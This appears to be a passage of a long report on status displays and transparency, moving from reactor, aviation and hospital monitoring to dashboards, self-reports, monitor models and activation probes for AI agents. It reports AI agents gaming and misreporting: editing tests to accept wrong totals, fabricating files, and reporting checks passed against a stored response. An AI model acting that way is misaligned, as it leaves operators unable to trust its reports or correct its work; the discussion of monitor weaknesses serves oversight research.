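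In a study from her own laboratory, Rajabiyazdi also found no evidence that showing people the rationale for a machine-learning aid's conclusion improved reliance, trust, performance or workload. Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged the condition of parts in a hydraulic system with help from the aid. They could see which sensor features had weighed most in its conclusion, the decision rules that led to it, or both. The task is close to the amber-light problem, because the students were trying to find out what was wrong with a machine. But they were students using a new tool, and a sensor feature may mean much more to a technician who has repaired the pump before.

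### Reactor crews and hidden automation

Experiments with professional crews better test whether expertise makes transparency useful. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in full-scope nuclear simulators, which reproduce the behaviour of a whole plant. The experiments tested whether crews work better when the displays show what automation is responsible for, what it is doing and what effects it has.

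The first two experiments dealt with automation of single components in a power plant. An interlock, for example, prevents a pump from starting unless certain valves are open. A controller adjusts a valve to hold a water level steady, and a protection system shuts equipment down before it is damaged. The experiments also covered limitation functions and automatic programs. These devices affect the plant even when nobody notices them, so a crew that doesn't know about an active interlock may waste time wondering why a pump won't start. In both experiments, transparency appeared to improve human performance.

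In the third experiment, the automation acted more like a colleague, taking over the plant and carrying out procedures, the written sequences of steps that crews otherwise perform themselves. Dedicated displays represented it as an agent. The benefits did not reappear. Rajabiyazdi summarises the pattern even less favourably, reporting that as the automation became more capable, participants who saw more information performed worst, although their trust was calibrated. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency may be a powerful remedy for hidden automation in single components, but designers should be cautious about extending it to agents.

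One of several possible explanations is that the crews already knew what the agent was doing. Licensed operators have practised the procedures many times, so a display of the current step would add little. But few of them could infer from a still pump that an interlock was active. If this explanation is right, transparency should help more with an agent whose next step is hard to guess, such as one that writes code.

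Alternatively, the information may have been in the wrong place. The agent had its own displays, so crews had to combine information from separate places to relate its actions to the plant. Under the proximity compatibility principle, information that people must combine should appear close together. The remedy would be to mark the agent's actions on the plant displays. For a coding agent, this would mean putting the reason for a change beside the changed lines instead of in a separate log.

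A display may not be able to replace involvement in the work. Bainbridge thought that understanding depends on making decisions and predictions, and a crew makes fewer of these when an agent carries out the procedure. The crew could then read every step on the screen and still lack that understanding. If this is the main problem, better displays won't help much, and designers should give operators more to decide.

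The three experiments can't separate these explanations, because the third differed from the others in the kind of automation, the amount of work it took over and the form of the display. An experimenter could test the second explanation directly by keeping the procedure agent for all crews and moving its information onto the plant displays for half of them. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, perhaps because licensed crews are scarce and expensive.

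An operator of AI agents works with both kinds of automation. Agent seven carries out a long sequence of steps, like the procedure agent, but it runs inside software that retries commands, blocks forbidden ones and cuts off slow ones. These functions resemble interlocks and controllers. By analogy with the first two experiments, showing the operator that a permission rule has just blocked agent seven might help her more than a running account of its plan.

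### Army pilots who did better with less

A recent US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, even found that transparency did harm. It tested 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. The pilots did four tasks at once in a desktop simulation: pressing buttons when lights came on, answering radio calls to their own callsign, keeping a drifting circle on target and moving fuel between tanks.

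Automation could take over any of the four tasks. A model estimated workload from the combination of tasks under way, and when estimated workload was too high or too low, the automation took over or returned whichever task would help most. Each pilot flew four sessions. The display was either transparent, showing the automation's state and rationale, or opaque, with much less context. The handoff was either forced or voluntary, with the pilot deciding whether to accept help. Vogl and colleagues predicted that transparent displays would lower workload and improve both situation awareness and trust.

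All three predictions failed. Transparent displays increased the pilots' workload and made them less efficient at managing the tasks and monitoring the lights. Pilots with the opaque display understood the situation better and anticipated better what would happen. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. The effects on workload and situation awareness were sizeable, at 0.35 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 means that the display made no difference to a measure and 1 that it explained all the variation.

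The kind of handoff affected awareness more (0.58 on the same scale). Pilots who chose when to hand over a task understood the situation much better, and they trusted and relied on the automation more appropriately. The best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handoffs, and the worst was a transparent display with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with more detail at selected moments or on request.

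Differences between the tasks explain much of the contrast with the vehicle-selection experiments. The Western Australian students had one decision to make, and the extra information helped them make it. The Army pilots had four tasks that needed their eyes and hands, and the rationale gave them more to scan. Knowing the reason for automating the fuel-tank task did not help them keep the circle on target. An operator deciding whether to stop an agent is in the students' position, but she is closer to the pilots' when she is doing her own work while agents keep reporting their reasons.

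The study also doesn't establish how well pilots would catch serious mistakes by the automation, because it used one simple simulation and measured workload, awareness and trust. A transparent display that takes up attention every minute could still be worth having if it revealed one dangerous error a year, but the pilots' poorer comprehension makes it hard to assume they would have noticed the error. The benefit of voluntary handoffs may also come partly from the warning they give, because a pilot who has to approve a change will almost certainly know about it.

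### The dispute over the level model

These mixed results have led to criticism of the model itself. Skraaning and colleagues say that its foundations are weak, that its content and structure are ambiguous, and that it is meant to explain too much. Much of their case rests on the engineering distinction between verification, which is checking whether a display implements the model, and validation, which is checking whether operators then benefit as the model predicts.

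When they checked, they found that displays supposedly built on the same levels had different contents. Some interfaces put information that belonged to one level on another, or repeated it on several. Even designers in the laboratory that developed the model interpreted it differently. Bhaskara and co-workers independently noticed the same inconsistencies in 2020. In the example of agent seven, "tests failing" describes a current state but is also the agent's reason for acting, so a designer could defend placing it on level 1 or level 2. Two experiments on "level 2" may therefore have tested different things, and a failure in one is little evidence about the other.

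To judge whether the model had been validated, Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the results for each outcome. Performance sometimes improved as predicted, but not always from one level to the next. Effects on workload were mostly weak or confined to some aspects of workload. Effects on trust were sometimes compelling and sometimes limited to certain parts of an experiment. Situation awareness, which gave the model its name, had the weakest support. Three of the studies reported no observations of it, one found small effects on some measures, and another found no effects. Skraaning and colleagues concluded that it was too early to call the model verified or validated.

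The model's developers had described the evidence very differently. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reported that performance "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent, and that operators found transparent agents more trustworthy. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the programme and called the model an effective tool for shared understanding and for calibrating trust. Both papers came out before the 2020 criticism, and there doesn't seem to be a published point-by-point reply to it.

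The original 2014 report contains part of an answer. Chen and colleagues never claimed that operators need every level or that trust should rise with transparency, so an experiment in which level 3 adds nothing, or trust stays flat, does not refute them. But if any level may be unnecessary, and trust may go up or down, the model makes few predictions that an experiment could contradict. The claim of consistent improvement is also hard to reconcile with the convoy experiments, in which extra information brought complacency back. Chen and Wright co-wrote both papers.

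Boyce and colleagues, who worked with the model themselves, claimed less for it. They found it effective for organising one's thoughts and making sure that a display meets its information requirements, but wrote that turning the theory into a design was not easy. The designer of agent seven's display could use the model as a checklist for including the goal, the reason and the expected result, but she would still have to test which of them her operators can use while eleven other agents are running.

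## Accidents, hospital records and control-room rules

Accident reports describe unplanned failures in equipment that crews used every day, whereas in experiments researchers choose what will fail and participants usually expect a failure. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) used aviation reports to ask why automation makes trouble hard to notice. In two of his cases, an autopilot masked a fault by correcting for it.

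### Faults that an autopilot corrected

In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The uneven thrust would normally have turned the plane to the right, but the autopilot corrected for it more and more, until it reached its limit and could no longer keep the plane stable. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control, and it was badly damaged. According to Norman, the crew was unaware of the developing problem and then had too little time to find the cause.

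The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, reported that the crew had noticed the engine trouble and were trying to restart the engine. The Board blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to watch the flight instruments, and it named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The autopilot therefore probably hid how close it was to its limit, rather than the engine fault.

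The other case ended better. In a 1987 voluntary report to NASA, a captain described a fuel leak at 35,000 feet. The second officer was feeding all three engines from tank two, but saw that the level in tank three was falling. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The plane began to roll because one side was about 2,000 pounds heavier than the other. The second officer came back and reported fuel streaming from the wing. Until it was disconnected, the autopilot had kept the plane level, which removed the most obvious sign of the leak.

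Norman argued that the fault in such cases is missing feedback, not automation itself. An autopilot can keep a plane level without showing the crew how much correction that takes. A designer asked only to build a working autopilot can therefore do so without providing any feedback.

Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had instead handed control to a first officer who flew by hand. As the plane pulled harder to one side, the first officer would probably have remarked that he was correcting more and more, and wondered why. The captain would have known about the trend long before anyone knew the cause. Norman was still planning a formal test of this thought experiment.

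A third case shows that people can fail to give feedback too. In 1979, a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated while flying the approach. The first officer told him they were too low and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered anyone, so his silence didn't seem unusual. When captains feigned subtle incapacitation in a United Airlines simulator study, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman used the Cape Cod crash to show that poor feedback can cause accidents without any automation. The crash also weakens his comparison, since a human colleague may be less forthcoming than the first officer he imagined.

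The crews in both autopilot cases could in theory have seen the correction, because the autopilot moved the pilots' own controls. Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer again missed the position of the control wheel, even though he had read the original report. This suggests that a component-level display will not prevent masking by itself, because separate readings help only if someone looks at them at the right time.

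Norman preferred continual, unobtrusive feedback, like the informal talk of a good crew, to more alarms. An instrument typically sounded a buzzer or flashed a message when its reading crossed a single threshold, and he thought the number and unreliability of these alarms caused much of the difficulty. But he admitted that nobody knew how to build the feedback he wanted. A programmer could easily write a monitor for excessive wheel correction, or for fuel disappearing from the wrong tank, but the next fault would involve a different system. A monitor for faults in general would have to account for how all the systems fit together. Norman concluded that automation should become either less intelligent or more so, because it could take over the work but couldn't handle every abnormality or explain itself.

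### A valve light, a horn and a hidden function

Three better-known accidents also involved poor displays, but in different ways. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A control-room light went out when the valve received the command to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before they shut a backup valve. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also criticised the alarm system. More than a hundred alarms had gone off early on, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones.

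The valve light showed one signal from one valve, so it wasn't an aggregated display. The problem was that it showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. More lights of the same kind would not have helped, but a sensor on the valve itself might have.

Helios Airways flight 522 took off from Cyprus in August 2005 with its cabin pressurisation set to manual, so the cabin did not pressurise properly as the plane climbed. A warning horn sounded. The plane, a Boeing 737, used the same horn on the ground to warn of a wrong take-off setting, and according to the Greek investigators, the pilots mistook it for that warning. They lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and the plane flew on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

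This accident concerns aggregation because one sound stood for two conditions that needed different remedies. The pilots detected a problem but misdiagnosed it. In principle they could have worked out what the horn meant, since a take-off warning makes no sense in the air, but they were running short of oxygen. With a separate sound for cabin pressure, they would not have had to work it out.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, placed further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle. As Skraaning and colleagues explain, faulty sensors triggered MCAS in two accidents, wrongly forcing the nose towards the ground. The pilots had to counteract a function that their manual and transition training had left out. Boeing's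 meeting minutes record one motive for the omission, a concern that emphasising MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact."

Aggregation played a small part here. Boeing had considered a light to alert pilots to an MCAS failure, but later merged it with the failure indicator for the speed trim system, which it had come to regard as including MCAS. A separate light might not have helped much, because Boeing meant it to show failures of MCAS, not each activation. The software was responding as designed to a wrong reading, so the light could have stayed off. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that even a hidden MCAS might have been safe if, among other changes, it had required several sensors to agree.

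Helios is the only one of these accidents in which the main factor was a display that combined different conditions. The others are stronger evidence for measuring the right thing and showing when automation is working unusually hard.

Accident investigations cannot show how often a kind of display causes harm. Investigators study flights that crashed, but hardly anyone files a report when an autopilot corrects a small imbalance and the plane lands safely, or when a crew interprets an ambiguous horn correctly. Without a count of those flights, nobody can calculate a rate or tell whether a different display would have prevented more accidents than it caused. Norman noted that accident rates had fallen as automation spread. Investigators also know which reading mattered, so it can look more conspicuous to them than it did to the crew.

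### One score for each hospital patient

Hospital wards can provide better evidence on rates, because staff monitor every patient whether or not anything goes wrong. Hravnak and colleagues studied software that combined heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen into a single index of instability. The study took place in a 24-bed step-down unit, a ward for patients who no longer need intensive care but still need close monitoring.

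In the 2008 study, staff couldn't see the index. Over eight weeks, 59 of 326 patients met the hospital's criteria for calling its emergency team because of unstable breathing or circulation, but such instability led staff to call the team for only seven. The index gave an average of 6.3 hours' warning of emergencies. That average is misleading because the warnings were either longer than six hours or no longer than 45 minutes.

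The follow-up, *Cardiorespiratory instability before and after implementing an integrated monitoring system* (2011), compared those eight weeks with eight later weeks, after 16 weeks of preparation, in which nurses saw the index and followed a set procedure when it raised an alert. The share of patients with at least one reading outside the limits was similar, at 35% and then 33%. But patients spent less time outside the limits, and episodes that were both serious and persistent became fewer and shorter. The index usually crossed its alert threshold before a reading crossed its limit, by about nine minutes on average.

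These results suggest that the index helped nurses respond sooner when patients became unstable but didn't prevent the instability. That supports the argument that a summary can direct scarce attention. The nurses kept their ordinary monitors, so the study tested a summary added to separate measurements rather than a replacement for them.

The design can't establish that the index caused the improvement, because there was no comparison ward and other changes in the unit between the two periods could have contributed. The nurses received training and a response procedure along with the index, and these might have helped without it. The study measured instability with the same vital signs the software used to calculate the index, so it provides little evidence about patients who deteriorated in ways those signs didn't capture.

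### A summary display in every control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also required a summary display after an accident, the one at Three Mile Island. *Experience in the review of utility control room design review* traces the decision to the inquiries that followed. The presidential commission criticised the NRC for concentrating on equipment and ignoring the people who used it. An NRC task force then recommended that every plant install a safety parameter display. The NRC approved the requirement in November 1980 and clarified it in December 1982, according to *Safety parameter display systems*, a review written ten years later.

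*A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept* describes the display as a detection aid. At Three Mile Island, it might have helped the crew see that the reactor was losing coolant, but it would not necessarily have led them to the stuck valve.

Early versions often worked badly. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-10* reports that three of six plants surveyed had serious problems with the display's availability. Some systems had broken down, and others gave such unreliable data that operators "justifiably" avoided them. One user said the system "has never run for twenty-four hours straight without a failure." The plants kept no records of the display's performance, so the surveyors had to judge the extent of the problem from users' and technicians' accounts.

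The NRC published a review of the industry's progress, *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems* (Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues, 1989). Partlow, an associate director at the agency, sent it out with a checklist for the companies that ran the plants. The displays could still fail long afterwards, as when the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas lost its display in June 2006 because of a fault in the link between the computer and the panel.

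### When the display itself is degraded

The Wolf Creek failure is one of many events in a collection that the NRC published in December 2025. The collection also includes a count by Brill (2000), who found 385 events involving digital control systems over five years, or 8% of all the event reports nuclear plants filed. About a third of the 385 concerned the displays and controls that operators use. That category also included staff mistakes and faulty procedures, so the share of events in which a display itself failed was probably smaller. The 8% is a share of reported events, not a failure rate per hour of operation.

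The closest case to a green light hiding a degradation occurred at the Perry plant in Ohio in November 2007. A power supply for the system that controls feedwater, the water that reactors turn into steam, had become too weak to carry its full load, but its status light still showed normal operation. When a second power supply failed, both turbine-driven feedwater pumps stopped and the reactor shut down on low water level. A backup cooling system then started but stopped because it was wrongly set up, although its status light had shown that it was ready. Each light showed a simple state without showing whether the equipment could do its job under load.

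Bainbridge had asked who would notice if an alarm system stopped working. At one plant, nobody noticed for more than an hour that the panel of alarm windows above the operators had frozen. Someone had made a keyboard entry that froze the panel because a switch was in the wrong position. An operator found out only when a separate printer recorded an alarm and the matching window didn't light up. The crew had no procedure for a loss of alarms and no training in checking that the panel still worked. A frozen screen can be just as misleading, because it may have stopped on a normal reading. At an overloaded chemical plant, operators kept moving valves while they waited for a screen to respond, which made the disturbance worse and led to an emergency shutdown.

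A display can mislead operators even when it is designed to measure the right thing. At Dresden in Illinois, the control room showed an open relief valve as closed, much as at Three Mile Island, but this time because the position sensor had failed. The operators misunderstood the plant's state and were surprised when the temperature rose in the pool that absorbs the steam.

A calculated value can also carry an error from one of its inputs. In June 2006, software at the St. Lucie plant in Florida slightly underestimated feedwater flow. The plant's computers used that figure to calculate reactor power, so the power display also read too low. An operator trusted the display and raised the power above the licensed limit.

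Sometimes operators knew that something was wrong but couldn't find out what. In 2007, a faulty diode at the North Anna plant in Virginia falsely triggered the emergency injection of water into the reactor. The crew correctly judged the signal false and reset one of its two channels, but they couldn't reset the other and didn't know why. Meanwhile, a relief valve opened and closed about fifty times, and 2,800 gallons of reactor coolant flowed into the basement of the containment building. The NRC argues that the crew would have acted much sooner if the control room had had an indication that the logic had not reset. This is plausible, but the need for a particular indication is easier to see after an event than before it.

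The NRC's analysis of one feedwater valve controller avoids part of this problem because it started from possible failures instead of those that had caused trouble. It covered 22 ways in which the controller's signals or power could fail while the plant ran at full power. Five would end automatic control of the valve. The operators' displays contained information about each, but no alarm would draw attention to it. The other 17 would leave automatic control working but reduce the system's functionality, and eight of those would not show on any display. These figures describe one design and don't account for how likely each failure is, but they show that a design can contain masking that no accident has yet revealed.

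### Rules for showing degradation

The NRC wants designers to do this kind of analysis themselves by tracing each possible failure to what the operator would see. They could also compare the pattern of readings from a serious accident with that from a failed sensor. If the patterns look alike, a crew may confuse the two events, and the designer can add a reading that distinguishes them. The NRC accepts that doing this for every display in a modern plant would take a lot of work, and suggests concentrating on the actions and displays most important to safety.

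Its other recommendations concern the display itself:

- Alarms should show that the control system is degraded, and an alarm should alert operators when a function is no longer under automatic control.
- Operators should be able to compare the system's current performance with its usual performance, including delays in its signals.
- The display should mark readings that the software has found to be wrong or cannot confirm.
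- Measured values should look different from calculated ones, so that operators know which readings depend on others.

The last recommendation may become less practical as plants add sensors. The NRC concedes that operators will find it harder to process many direct measurements, and that much of the safety information on digital displays is already calculated. More alarms for degraded equipment could also add to the overload that Norman described, so designers still have to decide which degradations should trigger an alarm.

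Much of this guidance is now part of the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, which the agency revised in July 2020. Reviewers use them to assess a plant's displays, including its safety parameter display and the large displays the crew shares. The guidelines are not legal requirements, and a reviewer may accept a design that departs from them. Many of the studies behind the guidance on degradation tested students with simple simulated systems, and the NRC calls for confirmation with professional operators in realistic conditions.

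### What crews want from an overview

Braseth and Fernandes (2024), in *Overview Displays for Nuclear Control Rooms*, showed eight crews of professional operators, 28 people in all, one of two large shared overview displays per crew and then interviewed them. The operators' answers suggested that an overview should present the key data that guide action in normal and abnormal situations, stay stable so that everyone knows where to look, and leave detailed work to individual workstations.

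The crews liked graphs of trends and graphs that showed whether quantities were in balance, both of which show information that a single status light leaves out. The operators had concerns about how readable and consistent the displays were. Braseth and Fernandes also suggest that a shared overview gives the crew common ground. This benefit matters less to someone who works alone supervising AI agents.

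The interviews recorded what operators thought would help them, not whether they detected faults sooner or diagnosed them better. Operators can prefer a display that doesn't improve their work, as the experiments on transparency showed. Braseth and Fernandes found that the operators' answers agreed with the main industry standards, but avoided calling the answers "best practices" because of weaknesses in their procedure. The agreement also gives only limited independent support for the answers, since the operators may have learned to work with displays built to those standards. Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald ran two studies of performance, reported in *Measuring nuclear control room operators' performance in the context of overview displays*, because little had been documented about how overview displays affect it.

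## What the status signal of an AI agent measures

A control-room overview draws on instruments that measure pressure, temperature and flow, but no instrument measures whether an AI agent is doing the right work. The designer of an agent's status light therefore has to choose what to base it on: technical records of whether the agent is running and connected, the agent's own report, a second model's assessment of its work, or measurements of the agent's internal activations.

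### Technical records

Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, proposed a common format for technical records. Each agent sends short messages about its state to a server, which passes every change on to dashboards and other software. Version 0.1 is a draft for discussion that no standards body has endorsed, but it spells out in unusual detail what a technical status can contain. It keeps five dimensions separate:

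- Lifecycle: whether the agent is idle, busy, paused, shut down or out of contact.
- Health: whether it works normally, or is degraded, out of budget, held back by a provider's rate limit or missing a tool that it needs.
- Task: how far each task has got, for example working, retrying, awaiting approval, completed or failed.
- Floor: in a conversation between several agents, which one is speaking and which are waiting to speak.
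- Governance: whether an operator or a guardrail (software that screens what agents do) has restricted the agent, for instance by quarantining it.

An agent can be busy, degraded and awaiting approval at the same time, which a single colour can't show. Because "retrying" is a separate state, an operator could also see some of the repeated attempts that a display of completed steps leaves out. She would still need a count to tell an agent that retries one step in fifty from one that retries one in three.

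ASP gives a missing message a definite meaning. In ordinary software monitoring, a missing record may mean that nothing happened, that the monitoring system dropped the record to save space, or that the agent has stopped running. Under ASP, each agent declares how often it will make contact, and the server marks it "unreachable" after two and a half intervals without a message. In one example, the server marks a web-browsing agent with a ten-second interval unreachable 25 seconds after its last message. The dashboard still shows the agent's last known task but labels it stale, because the agent may no longer be working on it. The nuclear plant's alarm panel, which froze for more than an hour, had no label to show the crew that its information was out of date.

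Contact alone doesn't prove that work is advancing, as the Azure engineers found when failing machines kept sending heartbeats. To detect this, ASP has an optional counter that the agent increases whenever it completes a step, such as a call to a model or a tool. If the counter goes too long without increasing during a task, the server marks the agent "stalled". This would catch a blocked agent but not one that is repeating itself, since every repeat of the same useless search counts as a completed step. A sensible time limit on the task would eventually catch the second kind, if one had been set.

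Other components can also report on an agent. If an agent reports good health while another agent's calls to it keep timing out, the server displays both reports, and dashboards should highlight the disagreement. This rule targets what Huang and colleagues called gray failure. Gosmar and colleagues leave open whether several such reports of problems should together change the agent's displayed health.

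Gosmar and colleagues' example dashboard shows twelve agents. A strip across the top has one coloured segment per agent, with totals beside it. Below it, a table lists the agents by how much attention they need, starting with an unreachable agent and a quarantined one. Each row gives the agent's lifecycle, health, task and floor states and the age of its last heartbeat. The layout combines a summary with detail on each agent, which in theory should help an operator who is short of time. But the data are invented, and Gosmar and colleagues still list trials by independent adopters as future work.

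### Healthy on every dimension

Suppose the operator asks agent seven to get the payment tests to pass, and it edits the tests so that they accept wrong totals. An ASP dashboard would show this:

| Dimension | Displayed state | Why the state is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Busy | The agent is working |
| Health | Healthy | Its model, tools and budget are all available |
| Task | Working, then completed | It finished without an error |
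| Floor | Not joined | It works alone |
| Governance | Normal | Nobody has flagged it |

The operator would be wrong to leave the agent alone, even though every entry is correct. ASP messages never carry prompts or outputs. This keeps confidential material off the server, but it also means the operator can't learn from the messages what the agent did to the tests. Only the governance entry could change, and only if a guardrail or a person checked the work itself. The accuracy of the light would then depend on the quality of that check.

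Some of the entries are also less independent of the agent than they look. Only the server can mark an agent as unreachable or stalled, but the agent itself normally reports that it is busy or healthy, or that its task is complete. Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent taken over by an attacker can keep sending well-formed false states indefinitely.

### The agent's own report

A written report can cover what technical records leave out, such as what the agent was trying to do, why it chose a method and what it left undone. However, the same model does the work and writes the report, so if agent seven has misunderstood the instruction, it will probably report that it completed the task as it understood it.

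*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that reviews other people's studies, describes worse cases. Some agents misrepresent what their tools returned. Others have concealed failures by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach, or fabricating files.

A report can also mislead when every number in it is right. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex five tasks adapted from documented problems. In one, Codex had to speed up an experiment and check that a connection to an outside service worked. It correctly reported that four out of four checks had passed, but the checks had used a stored response, and Codex had sent the service no live request. An operator who reads "4 of 4 checks passed" has little reason to open the trace. In another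 task, Codex reported that adding training data had raised a classifier's accuracy from 71.67% to 75%. Eight of the 80 added samples were altered copies of the data used to measure accuracy, so the gain was not good evidence of improvement.

Many agents also display their reasoning, the text that the model writes while it works. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that this text doesn't always reflect what drove an action, though it may seem closer to the cause than a report written afterwards. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) rejected asking a chatbot to explain itself, because such explanations are often convincing but spurious. Their point concerns explanations that older models gave on request, so it applies only loosely to reasoning that a newer agent writes before it acts.

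Displayed reasoning is more useful for raising suspicion than for reassurance. The operator learns what she needs to know if agent seven's reasoning mentions changing the expected totals, but much less if it doesn't, because the agent may have changed them anyway. A light that turns amber on suspicious reasoning could therefore be worth having even if a green light is only weak evidence that the agent behaved properly.

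Operators can test how far to trust an agent's reports. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing its summaries with the raw log of its actions, or planting an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether the agent admits that it can't do it. The planted task shows how the agent reports one obvious failure, but it gives less information about failures the agent hasn't recognised, such as the check on a stored response.

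### Another model's verdict

Comparing reports with logs takes time, so a designer may hand the job to a second model, often called a monitor. The light then shows the monitor's opinion of the agent's work. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test whether monitors can find consequential choices that an agent has not brought to the user's attention. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

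- SpecGAP removes several conditions from the written requirements for a piece of software. The code still implements them, and the monitor has to find the important behaviour that the requirements no longer mention.
- SilentSwap leaves the requirements alone and makes five changes to the code that contradict them. The software's existing tests still pass.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to identify the decision that the user should have checked.

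Eight models served as monitors. Each received either the raw material or a graph that Sun and colleagues' software had built from it, which grouped related evidence and kept links to the sources. The software uses no language model, so it can't introduce errors of interpretation, though it may leave out relevant material.

In SilentSwap, scores for understanding what had changed ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 out of 1 with the raw material and from 0.16 to 0.73 with the graph. A status light based on the existing tests would have stayed green for all 500 changes, so even the weaker monitors could add information. In FeedbackTrace, scores for naming the right decision ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 with the raw trace and from 0.28 to 0.52 with the graph. These monitors were told that every session contained such a decision, but an operator's monitor would not have that information.

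In a separate test without that help, three of the models had to classify 100 sessions, half of which contained a decision worth raising with the user. The last column below is calculated for a hypothetical case in which one session in ten contains such a decision.

| Monitor and material | Sessions flagged correctly, of 50 | Sessions flagged wrongly, of 50 | Flags that would be right at one in ten |
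|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw trace | 45 | 44 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, graph | 47 | 42 | 11% |
| Kimi K3, raw trace | 25 | 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K3, graph | 29 | 15 | 18% |
| GLM-5.3, raw trace | 23 | 18 | 12% |
| GLM-5.3, graph | 27 | 8 | 27% |

Luna flagged nearly everything, so its verdicts carried almost no information. An operator who saw only its 90% detection rate would think it the best of the three monitors. GLM-5.3 with the graph was much more selective, but if one in ten cases had a real problem, nearly three-quarters of its flags would be false. When it raised no flag, it would be right 94% of the time, compared with 90% for a light that always showed green.

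Sun and colleagues found that these three models had the complete evidence in view every time they failed on FeedbackTrace. Most failures in the other two parts also occurred with the evidence in view. Giving a monitor more of the trace may therefore help less than one would expect, just as operators sometimes fail to use a more transparent display. Longer traces also seem to be harder for monitors, and these are the ones an operator would most like to hand over. On average, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest FeedbackTrace sessions and 42% of the longest, although the longer sessions may also have been harder in other ways.

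The benchmark also has weaknesses. Two language models graded the answers that required judgement, and their average scores for the same monitor on FeedbackTrace differed by about 0.1. The correct answers in FeedbackTrace also come from users' objections, and users can object only to what they notice. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well monitors find the subtle decisions that nobody questioned, which are the ones operators most need help with.

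Sun and colleagues also ran the five Codex tasks again with a review procedure based on the graph, and Codex disclosed the problem in all five. In one task it had to choose the classifier settings with the best performance, but the plan didn't define best performance. One setting raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut recall, the share of true cases found, from 100% to 33%. Without the review Codex chose accuracy and explained the assumption afterwards, but with the review it asked the user first. Such a question is more useful than a colour because it tells the operator what she has to decide. However, each task ran only once with the review and once without, so the comparison doesn't show how often the procedure works or how many needless questions it would raise.

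A monitor that runs on the same language model as the agent may share the agent's blind spots and approve its mistakes. Sun and colleagues used graders from two model families to reduce a similar risk in their scoring. A monitor built on a different company's model gives the operator some protection, but models trained on much the same text may still agree because they share the same errors.

### Gauges for a model's internal states

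A display can bypass what any model writes and read the calculations inside the agent's model. As a language model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms the list layer by layer. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise something in these numbers. It multiplies each activation *x* by a weight *θ*, adds the results and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

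*p* = σ(*x*₁*θ*₁ + *x*₂*θ*₂ + …), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

If a model had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 1, 0.5 and 2, the weighted sum would be 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, which the logistic function would convert to a probe output of 0.92. A dashboard could show this as a gauge reading 92%.

Viégas and Wattenberg proposed dashboards of this kind in 2023. They thought users would need to see the chatbot's "user model", its internal representation of the person it is talking to, and its "system model", its representation of itself. The Harvard study, which they co-wrote, introduced TalkTuner, a working dashboard for the user model. It showed how an open chatbot from Meta represented the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

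To train the probes, Chen and colleagues at Harvard collected 13,900 invented conversations in which language models played users with known characteristics. They added the beginning of a sentence to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's 5,120 activations per layer at the last token. Each probe learned to tell one category, such as "older adult", from the others. At the best layer, the probes were right for 94% to 98% of the conversations held back for testing. Those conversations were also invented, so the probes may be less accurate on real ones.

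In TalkTuner, every gauge starts at "unknown". As the conversation goes on, each shows the most likely category and the model's confidence as a percentage, and the user can open a list of the alternatives. The user can also overrule a gauge, for example by setting gender to "male", and the program then shifts the model's activations in the corresponding direction.

With this control, the Harvard group could check whether the gauges measure something that affects the chatbot's answers. When they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, a chatbot that had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii claimed that there were no direct ones. In tests with 30 questions per characteristic, shifting the activations along the direction that a gauge reads changed the answers as intended in 80% to 93% of cases. Separate probes, trained for control, succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases but were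 slightly worse at reading the characteristic. The direction that makes the best gauge therefore differs slightly from the one that most affects behaviour. A gauge may partly track something that usually accompanies the cause of the behaviour, so it can be accurate in tests and still fail when one occurs without the other.

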